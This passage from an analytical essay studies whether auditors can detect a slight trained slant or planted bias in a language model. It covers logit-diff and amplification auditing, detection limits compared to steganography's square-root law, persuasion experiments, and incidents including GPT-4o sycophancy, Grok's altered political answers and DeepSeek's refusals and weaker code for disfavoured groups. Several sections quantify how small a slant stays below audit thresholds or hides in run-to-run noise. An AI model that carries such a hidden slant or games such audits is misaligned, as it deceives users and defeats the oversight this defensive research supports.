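where c is how much the gap g changes per unit of movement in the weights. Lowering the temperature increases 1/T². But if one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster, and the signal disappears. If the two are tied, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ and the ratio grows without limit.

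Rounding and server fluctuations make exact ties fairly common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. To find them, the experimenters sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced different replies as border inputs. With up to 2,000 prompts per service, they found at least one border input on 76% of 131 commercial services. They then sampled each border input 50 times for reference. Each later check sampled three replies to each of five border inputs.

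In tests on altered versions of nine open models, the border-input method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only replies scored 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. After a single step of fine-tuning, the border-input method still scored 0.87. It could not test two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token of output was not visible.

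Like log-probability tracking, this method detects any change without identifying it. Auditors might be able to adapt it to detect slants. A rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to a log-probability gap of 0.08 between two answers, so on a tied question about accounting software, a temperature of 0.01 would increase the slanted model's 52% to 99.97%. One such question would be weak evidence, since almost any retraining would break the tie in one direction or the other. Finding that 19 of 20 ties broke toward Company A would be much stronger evidence, although ordinary retraining may also shift answers to related questions in the same direction. Chauvin and colleagues used arbitrary short prompts, so it's unclear how easily an auditor could find 20 tied questions on one topic.

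### Finding out what changed

An auditor with full access to the logits of both the suspect model and an earlier checkpoint can check which tokens have become more likely. *Diff Mining* does this by running both models on the same 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first 30 positions in a passage, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the earlier model to the later one. It then gives the auditor the tokens that appear in the most lists.

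The passages don't have to be about the subject of the hidden training. For the model with 52 false beliefs about how AI graders mark answers, "AI" appeared in 61% of the lists and "chocolate" in 12.5%. The most frequent tokens pointed to about a third of the beliefs, and changing the passages revealed others. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which matched a belief that graders reward colour words in Spanish answers. Mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who uses only one kind of text could therefore miss a bias that shows up with another.

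A manipulator might try to hide biased data among ordinary data. To test whether this works, the experimenters trained small Qwen models on false claims about baking cakes, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. They compared Diff Mining with a method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which looks for differences in internal activity between the trained model and a baseline. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture, and its lists were more useful to an AI agent trying to guess what the training had been about. But the older method has an advantage for auditors without a recent checkpoint, because it still revealed the subject of the training when the baseline was the original pre-trained model instead of the assistant made from it.

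None of these experiments tested a slight bias. The models had learned false facts, odd habits or whole personalities. The closest case is a model that learned a preference for cats from number sequences. "Cats" appeared in 11.7% of the lists in that case, but the training was also meant to produce a strong preference.

Diff Mining ranks tokens by how much their logits rose, so in principle it can detect a rise of any size. A rise of 0.08 in the logit for Company A's name could put it on the list if few other tokens rose by more, but after an ordinary update many probably would. Kempf and colleagues found that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two releases of Google's Gemini. The method also covers only tokens that rose, so it could miss a slant that makes the rival's name less likely. If Company A's name did appear, the auditor would still have to find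 out whether the model now praises or criticises the company.

Another approach is to exaggerate the difference between the models until it becomes obvious. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* uses this to find rare behaviours that standard tests miss. The auditor generates text from artificial logits:

amplified logit = later logit + a × (later logit − earlier logit)

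If a is 9, the gap of 0.08 becomes 0.8, and the 2-point slant grows until the model picks Company A 69% of the time. About 100 answers per model would then be enough to detect it. This adds nothing on a forced choice, because the auditor can read the original gap directly. It could be more useful in open conversation, where a slant too slight to notice might become an obvious preference for one company.

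But amplification exaggerates every other effect of the training by the same factor, including benign changes and differences caused by the random seed. Too much amplification also makes the text incoherent, and *Diff Mining* notes that a token with a very low probability may need that much.

Amplification can also help estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended a model with a less safe variant, measured harmful behaviour in the blends where it was common, and extended the trend to the safer model. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reduced the number of answers that must be checked.

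In their main example, a base model sometimes writes insecure code for comparing two secret passwords, and fine-tuning has made this mistake rarer. They reverse the effect of the fine-tuning and keep going beyond the base model:

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) − log Z

At α = −1 the formula gives the fine-tuned model, and at α = 0 it gives the base model. Larger values of α make the mistake more common. Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

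To choose α, they generate 128 completions at each of several values and calculate how far the output has moved from the base model's, without checking any completion for mistakes. In the example, this led them to α = 4.5, where the mistake is common but far from universal. They then generate 1,024 new completions and check them all, and in the example 124 contained the mistake. They use the token probabilities of those 124 to calculate how steeply the failure rate rises with α, then follow that slope back to estimate the rates for the two real models.

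Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where counting can take hundreds of thousands of completions. On longer pieces of code, one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, and short programming tasks.

Accuracy to within a factor of three is good for a rate of 1 in 100,000, but it cannot distinguish 52% from 50%, which differ by a factor of 1.04. ALE is therefore better suited to triggered behaviours. An auditor who already knew what the behaviour looked like might use it to estimate how often a trigger misfires, if amplifying the difference between two checkpoints makes misfires more common.

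An auditor who has both models' weights can also subtract one set from the other. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction of change in each block of weights, and reports that this isolates behaviours planted by fine-tuning. A slight bias introduced as part of a large, legitimate update may well not be in the strongest direction.

### What each level of access removes

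| What the auditor has | What becomes easier | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Detecting that something has changed, if border inputs exist | Measuring a slant still takes thousands of answers |
| Log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens | A forced choice needs one reading per prompt | Choosing prompts, measuring open-ended answers, and finding the topic |
| Full logits of the suspect model and an earlier checkpoint | The models themselves suggest what to test | Picking out a slight slant among ordinary changes |
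| Weights of both models | The auditor controls the hardware and can compare internal activity | Telling tampering from run-to-run noise |
| Weights, training data and the means to retrain | Repeated training runs reduce run-to-run noise | Paying for the runs, and detecting tampering that the data does not contain |

Each row includes the advantages of the rows above it, with one exception. An outsider who has log-probabilities for the suspect model but no earlier checkpoint can measure the model's recommendation rate exactly on a set of prompts, but still needs a baseline to compare it with.

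Sampling noise is the easiest part of the problem for the developer's own auditors to solve. Once they know the topic, they can measure a 2-point slant on a forced choice with a few dozen to a few hundred prompts. But they first have to search for the topic, and they need evidence about the training to show that someone planted the slant.

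## How much influence a slight slant can have

A manipulator who keeps a slant too small for an audit to detect still has some influence. The amount depends on how many answers the auditor collects and how many the model gives to users.

### What an audit leaves undetected

If an auditor collects n answers from each model and the untouched model is evenly divided, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is:

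δ = 2.80 × √(0.5 ÷ n), or about 2 ÷ √n

If the model gives users M relevant answers, a slant of that size changes about 2M ÷ √n of them from recommending the rival to recommending Company A.

Suppose M is one billion. An audit of 10,000 answers could then miss a slant of 2 points, which alters 20 million answers. If the auditor could check all one billion answers and another billion from the baseline, the slant that could go undetected would fall to about 0.006 points, or 63,000 altered answers.

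| Answers audited per model | Smallest shift detected | Altered answers per billion | Altered answers per billion if τ is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 points | 20 million | 44 million |
| 1 million | 0.2 points | 2 million | 40 million |
| 10 million | 0.06 points | 630,000 | 40 million |
| 1 billion | 0.006 points | 63,000 | 40 million |

The last column adds run-to-run noise (τ) and assumes the baseline is a single clean retraining. Even with unlimited retrainings, the figure for a full audit would be 28 million instead of 63,000. If τ were only 0.1 points, it would be 2.8 million.

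Without that noise, the number of answers a manipulator can alter undetected depends on whether the auditor checks more answers as the service grows. If the number of users doubles and the auditor still checks 10,000 answers, the manipulator can alter twice as many undetected. If the auditor always checks 1% of the answers, the manipulator can alter only about 41% more.

These limits assume 80% power. To keep the risk of detection by a 10,000-answer audit at 10%, the manipulator would have to keep the slant below about half a point, or 5 million altered answers. Auditors can also lower the limit by combining their results. Ten audits of 10,000 answers each have a combined limit of 0.6 points, instead of 2 for a single audit.

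### The square-root law of steganography

Steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking objects such as photographs, has a similar limit. According to *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010), the amount someone can safely hide grows only with the square root of the space available, so a picture with four times as many pixels can safely hold only twice as much hidden data.

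The simplest version of the proof treats a picture as n independent pixels, each of which is 0 or 1. Hiding a message of size m affects each pixel with probability m/n, and an affected pixel is 1 with probability q instead of the usual p. The message therefore changes the expected number of 1s by m(q − p), while chance moves that number by on the order of √n. As n grows, a detector that counts the 1s becomes almost perfect if m grows faster than √n. If m grows more slowly, altered and unaltered pictures become so similar that every detector becomes nearly useless.

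An auditor who reads everything the model produces is in the same situation, with answers in place of pixels. The second half of the proof is more informative about slants, because it means that no better test on the same yes-or-no data could get around the square-root limit. An auditor who can read token probabilities has better data, so the limit does not apply to them in this form.

The pixels in real pictures aren't independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), by Filler, Ker and Fridrich, proved the law for pictures in which each pixel depends on the one before it. An earlier paper, *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), tested three ways of hiding data in digital images against four detection methods, and the results followed the law closely. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) states the limit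 in the terms closest to a slant, as the number of symbols that can safely change, which is on the order of √n out of n.

Spreading a message over many pictures doesn't avoid the limit, because a detector can pool the evidence from all of them. Ker reports that the total amount that can be hidden again follows a square-root law under mild conditions. A manipulator who spread a slant over several models would face the same problem if auditors pooled their results.

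*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that the law is not universal. If the hidden message leaves the statistics of the pictures exactly as they were, the amount that can be hidden safely grows in proportion to n. This exception does not help a slant toward Company A, because the slant is meant to change how often the model recommends the company.

Another exception, uncertainty about the level of background noise, does apply. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and Zhou, 2016) discusses secret radio transmissions, where the person trying to detect them has to distinguish a faint signal from noise. If that person knows exactly how noisy the receiver is, the safe rate of transmission falls toward zero as the number of transmissions grows, but if they are unsure, the rate can stay at a constant level above zero. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard,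 Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) lists this kind of uncertainty among several known ways to exceed the square-root limit.

Run-to-run noise affects an audit in the same way, so the number of answers a manipulator can alter without leaving proof of tampering grows in proportion to M, no matter how many answers the auditor reads.

### An altered answer is not a changed mind

People can ignore a recommendation for Company A, or may have been about to choose it anyway. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that a small but systematic bias can have a meaningful effect over billions of interactions, but it does not measure how many people would change their minds. Experiments on biased assistants give some idea of this, although most tested a strong bias rather than a slight one.

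*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant political experiment. The researchers asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Some participants had a three-minute conversation with a model before answering, and the rest had none. The researchers instructed some models to argue for one side. They gave the others no such instruction, but chose them because they leaned furthest left or right on that topic.

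The instructed models moved people 10.6 percentage points further toward the model's side than the uninstructed models did. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.2 points. This suggests that a slight slant does little to change opinions, since even models with a measurable political lean did not persuade people just by discussing the topic.

But the experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect. The confidence interval includes odds ratios of up to 1.17 between conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models. If opinion is evenly split, that is a gap of about 4 points, or 2 points in each direction. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) had found an effect before the 2024 US presidential election, when three models that naturally favoured Joe Biden made participants lean further toward him after only five exchanges. That experiment was about a candidate and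 the later one was about policies, which may explain some of the disagreement.

A deliberately biased model can also affect how people would spend public money. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans to divide a city budget between four services and then discuss it with a model. Democrats who talked to a conservative-biased model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect. But the researchers told the model which side to take, so the bias was much stronger than a slight slant.

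Text that people only read or accept while doing something else can influence them too. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues. Some pages included an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction they emphasised. The effects on intended behaviour and policy support were smaller. For summaries that emphasised benefits, they were 0.09 and 0.04 standard deviations, neither statistically significant. A shift in attitude may therefore produce a much smaller shift in behaviour.

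In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that offered biased completions, and their attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract of the paper, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons among the topics. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

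*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant chose which ideas they saw, so even a person who judged every suggestion carefully could end up with a one-sided selection.

It is unclear how much warning people would help. Particle.news reports that warnings about possible bias made little difference to the effect of the writing suggestions. But in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a conversation with ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. That warning included the direction of the bias, which an auditor could provide only after identifying the slant.

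### What sponsored recommendations show

Shopping experiments are closer to the Company A example because they measure choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of eBooks choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

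| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Share of books they named as promoted that really were |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

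In the last column, people who noticed no bias count as zero. Even the openly persuasive chatbot made fewer than a quarter of its users suspicious. A slight slant would be far harder to notice, so an auditor can't rely on complaints to reveal one.

Showing sponsored books first was the mildest treatment and the closest to a slight slant. The share of sponsored choices was 4.4 percentage points higher than with the search engine, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 400 people per condition are too few to measure an effect that small.

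Users can also weaken a bias without knowing that it exists. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models a system prompt that mentioned sponsoring airlines. In 46.9% of trials, the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. A preference trained into a model might not disappear so easily, but a user who sees the prices side by side needs the model's recommendation less.

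Applying these results to a slight slant requires assuming that they extend that far, which is more reasonable for recommendations than for opinions. A 2-point slant toward Company A gives 2% of users a full, ordinary recommendation that they would not otherwise have received. If strong bias changes some users' choices, giving the same kind of answer to fewer users should change proportionally fewer choices. A slant in political tone instead changes everyone's answers very slightly. The effect on each person could be proportionally small, or there could be no effect until the change passes some threshold.

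### One example multiplied through

To estimate how many sales a slant could produce, suppose the following:

1. The model answers one billion questions from people choosing between Company A and its rival. A 2-point slant alters 20 million answers.
2. Each answer goes to a different person, and 5% of those people buy one of the two products. One million buyers have then seen an altered answer.
3. An altered answer changes the choice of 14% of those buyers. This is the difference that Salvi and colleagues found between the chatbot that hid its persuasion and the one that only showed sponsored books first.
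4. Nothing later changes the buyers' minds, such as a free trial or a colleague's advice.

Company A then gains about 140,000 sales, or 0.28% of the 50 million purchases in the example, so it would have trouble noticing the gain in its own sales figures. If 63,000 answers were altered, which an audit of all one billion would not detect, the company would gain about 440 sales. If 28 million were altered, which run-to-run noise might conceal, it would gain about 200,000.

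The 5% is invented, and the 14% comes from people choosing a book. The 14% could be too high for accounting software, because a business has more reason to compare products carefully and an ordinary recommendation may be less effective than deliberate persuasion. It could also be too low, since many buyers know less about accounting software than about books. The gain would be 10,000 sales if the real figure were 1%, and 500,000 if it were 50%.

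One billion answers is also far too many for accounting software alone and is more realistic for shopping or politics as a whole. With 10 million relevant answers, the same slant would alter 200,000 of them and produce about 1,400 sales.

### Which aims suit a slant

A slant is useful when small gains add up and the manipulator doesn't care whose choice changes, as in sales or public opinion. A company earns as much from a new customer in Leeds as from one in Lyon, so it doesn't have to decide in advance which of them will receive the altered answer.

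A slant is a poor way to bring about one particular event. Suppose the insider wants a ministry to give Company A a single large contract, and an official asks the model once which bidder to choose. A 2-point slant changes that answer only 2% of the time. A triggered behaviour with 70% recall, as in the models Lamerton and Roger trained, would produce the intended answer far more often. The same is true of sabotaging one piece of software or encouraging one person to commit an act of violence. For such aims, a triggered behaviour is the relevant threat, and the insider may find the risk of misfires worth taking.

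Good monitoring could also change what a manipulator attempts. Forethought argues that robust monitoring can limit a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. That would prevent most decisive acts, but the influence of many small actions could still accumulate.

Close contests are an exception, because many small effects can add up to decide a single event. Suppose ten million people vote, one in five asks the model about the election once, and a 2-point slant alters 40,000 of those 2 million answers. If an altered answer changes a vote 10% of the time, 4,000 people switch sides and the margin moves by 8,000 votes, or 0.08% of the total.

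The 10% figure is roughly the effect Aldahoul and colleagues found on policy opinions when a model argued for one side, but votes are probably harder to change. They cite research finding that the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by 0.8 points. At 1%, the margin moves by 800 votes. A shift that small would change the result only in a contest about as close as Florida's in the 2000 presidential election, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, and the manipulator can't know long in advance which contest will be that close.

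Repeated exposure could make a slant more effective than these one-off calculations suggest. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. Working with the biased AI also made their own judgements more biased.

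But a slight slant takes a long time to provide that much exposure. With a 2-point slant, people who ask 50 relevant questions receive one altered answer on average, and more than a third of them receive none. Aldahoul and colleagues also note that political persuasion usually fades quickly, so the effect of one altered answer may wear off before the person receives another.

The stronger counter-argument is that some advice feeds directly into decisions. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people who received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI advice chose from the groups equally. If people follow a model that closely, most altered answers will lead to altered decisions. If an AI agent chooses a supplier and places the order itself, every altered answer changes an order, so a 2-percentage-point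 slant moves 2% of orders.

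## Shifts in deployed models and how they were noticed

If one altered answer can give a manipulation away, people should notice recognisable behaviour long before they notice a slight shift. AI products in everyday use allow a rough check of this. Several changed in 2025 and 2026 in ways their developers had not intended or had not fully explained, and most of these changes have known dates for when they began and when people noticed them. Few were attempts at manipulation, and most did not come from training.

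### Answers that anyone could recognise

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025, at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, an xAI employee changed its system prompt. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, which Grok supplied before discussing attacks on white farmers.

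Users noticed the problem with Grok within hours, and xAI fixed it the same day. The company later said that a change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed code review. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who got the response after posting a photo from a dog show, concluded that somebody had hard-coded it and that it was appearing far more often than intended. She also noticed that the replies made nearly identical points, although a chatbot's answers normally vary.

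In the next incident, which lasted 16 hours, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July accidentally brought back old instructions. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X the following day.

Even conspicuous faults can take longer to fix. On 25 August 2025, a configuration error at Anthropic caused Claude to insert occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic took until 2 September to identify and undo the error, and has since added a test for unexpected characters. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of this fault and two others from the same weeks.

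### A change of manner

An April 2025 update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. One such reply could pass for friendliness, but the habit was easy to recognise over a few conversations. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

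The model had done well in OpenAI's pre-release checks of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and comparison results and released it.

The live comparison recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. With a hundred times as many users, the results would probably have favoured the flattering model even more clearly. The training may also have rewarded flattery, because it included a new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI suspects that this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also combined several changes that had each looked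 beneficial alone, so an auditor who tested them one at a time might have approved them all.

OpenAI has not published a figure for the size of the shift, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the audience at 500 million users a week. If one in 100,000 of them had complained, the company would have received 5,000 complaints.

### Worse answers that look ordinary

The other two faults at Anthropic in 2025 mostly made Claude's answers worse. Worse answers are harder to recognise as a sign of a fault, because a model that is working properly also makes mistakes. One fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)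 reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. *Model output quality* (2025) credits detailed user reports with helping Anthropic find the faults. The company's own evaluations had missed the decline. McAllister explains that they were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

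A rough calculation shows how hard the fault was to detect from average quality. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at half of its tasks and misrouting a request lowers its chance of success by 10 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by only 0.08 points, and detecting that takes about 6 million answers from before the fault and the same number from after it. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 1.6 points, and detecting that takes about 15,000 answers from each period. But a test that reaches only correctly configured servers will never detect the fault, however many answers it collects. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

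Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so some people got a run of poor answers while most got none.

The third fault worked most like a slant, because it changed which tokens Claude could choose. Rounding differences and a software bug sometimes excluded the most likely token, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the responsible change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault in that model.

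Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its products that made Claude seem less capable:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, and it told users about the change. They began complaining soon afterwards, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
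- On 26 March, a bug began to delete Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, Anthropic added strict length limits to the system prompt. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. After complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the limits on 20 April.

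Complaints about the first two changes were initially hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and internal tests did not reproduce the problems. Meanwhile, users compared benchmarks and prompts online to work out what had changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering.

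The 3% drop is the only shift here close in size to the 2-point slant. If it means 3 percentage points on a test that Claude passes about half the time, detecting it takes about 4,400 answers per version, or 1,700 pairs if one version passes and the other fails in a fifth of them. Anthropic found the drop only after complaints prompted it to look.

### Shifts that take a comparison to see

In February 2025, users of X discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI let users read the prompt. They might not have noticed the effect from replies alone, since an answer that leaves out a few sources looks normal. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. xAI co-founder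 Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added it without asking for approval.

Later that year, Grok's political answers moved more gradually. New York Times reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok with the different system prompts that xAI had used over time (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). According to FlowingData (2025), by 11 July answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right and about a third to the left. The rightward changes were mostly on government and the economy, and the leftward ones mostly on social issues such as abortion.

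The number of answers that moved in each direction is weak evidence of an overall lean. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, for example, coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The direction also changed from week to week. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* notes that the answers swung clearly to the left just after the Hitler incident and back days later.

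The Times also had better evidence than a count, because it knew which instructions had changed, and a business version of Grok without those instructions gave much more neutral answers. The reporters recreated the old versions by swapping prompts, so retraining could not explain the differences between versions. For the same reason, the method would have missed any slant xAI had trained into the model over those months.

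The DeepSeek case is probably the closest to a trained slant. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations of the system prompt that differed in whom the code was for. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the security of the code, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person also graded.

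R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, and in 19% when the prompt gave no such details. Anyone reading one of these programs would see only a security flaw of a kind that R1 often produces anyway.

The 27.2% comes from at most 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 and all the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap of 8.2 points or more in about 3% of comparisons. Three or four such gaps would be unsurprising among 120 comparisons with the plain prompt, so the Tibet example proves little on its own. The broader result is more convincing. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Its list of variations suggests that each topic appeared in about 12 variations, or 3,000 answers, which would be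 enough to detect a shift of about 3 points.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, which affected its code. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists the finding under 17 September, about eight months later.

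The same study found a behaviour that is much easier to recognise. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the program in detail in its written reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. Even one such exchange is suspicious, but only people who ask for code for Falun Gong will see it.

### Whether recognisable behaviour came to light sooner

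The table starts with the most recognisable behaviour. Some times end at the first public reports and others at the fix, because developers do not always say when they noticed a problem.

| Case | A single altered answer | Reported size | Time to exposure or fix | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Off-topic talk of "white genocide" | No rate published | Hours | Users on X |
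| Grok, July 2025 | Praise for Hitler | No rate published | 16 hours at most | Public replies on X |
| Claude, foreign characters | Thai or Chinese in English text | "Occasional" | 8 days | Users' reports and an internal investigation |
| DeepSeek, refusals | Refusal of an ordinary programming task | 45% of Falun Gong requests | 8 to 10 months | CrowdStrike's tests |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Excessive agreement | No rate published | 3 days | Early use and feedback |
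| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | No rate published | 15 days | Users' reports |
| Claude, misrouting | An ordinary mistake | 0.8% of requests, later 16% | 24 days to the jump in complaints | Users' reports |
| Claude Code, length limits | Slightly worse code | 3% on one test | 4 days | Complaints, then broader tests |
| Grok, political answers | A plausible opinion | Over half of 41 answers moved right | Up to 4 months | Newspaper's measurements |
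| DeepSeek, insecure code | An ordinary security flaw | From 19% to 27.2% | 8 months | CrowdStrike's tests |

Recognisable behaviour usually, but not always, came to light sooner. The fairest comparison is between the Grok cases, which involve one product and the same public audience. The two outbursts lasted less than a day, while the published measurement of the political shift came about four months after the first change it covered. However, a change in the prompts was noticed earlier. On 8 July, nearly two months before the Times published its results, Fortune (2025) quoted an observer who found Grok's newest prompt more aggressive than earlier ones.

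The Claude cases support the pattern less than their durations suggest. Anthropic fixed the foreign characters after 8 days and the misrouting after 30, but the fixes came only 2 days apart, during one investigation. The misrouting lasted longer mainly because it started earlier. The length limits lasted only 4 days because Anthropic was already looking for the cause of other complaints.

A behaviour is also more likely to be noticed when more people encounter it. Grok brought up South Africa in public replies to posts about everyday subjects, and GPT-4o's flattery reached hundreds of millions of people. R1's refusals were as easy to recognise as the flattery, but only a rare kind of request triggered them. A triggered behaviour can go unnoticed if it rarely appears without its trigger, but as Grok's replies show, it can be exposed quickly when it does.

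A sudden change is also easier to notice than a behaviour that was there from the start. ChatGPT's users could compare the new GPT-4o with the one they had used the week before. R1's users had no earlier version without the behaviour, so somebody had to think of comparing the code it wrote for Tibetan customers with the code it wrote for others.

### The shifts that nobody found

A list of discovered shifts omits those still undiscovered, so it makes detection look faster and more reliable than it is. Suppose slight slants take an average of five years to come to light, with the same chance of discovery each month. Eighteen months after their introduction, people would have found only about a quarter of them. Those would have taken an average of about eight and a half months to find, close to the figure for DeepSeek, even though the average for all the slants would be five years.

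The discovered cases are also likely to be larger than the undiscovered ones. A 2-point preference for one accounting package would probably not have attracted CrowdStrike's attention or prompted many forum complaints. Most of the Claude complaints came from programmers, who can see when their code doesn't work, while a customer who gets a reasonable recommendation for Company A has no such failure to report.

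The list also omits false alarms, where users thought a model had changed but nothing had happened. Since the only complaints it includes are those that led to a confirmed fault, we can't use it to judge how seriously a developer should take the next wave of complaints. Automated tests for any change in a model could rule out some false alarms.

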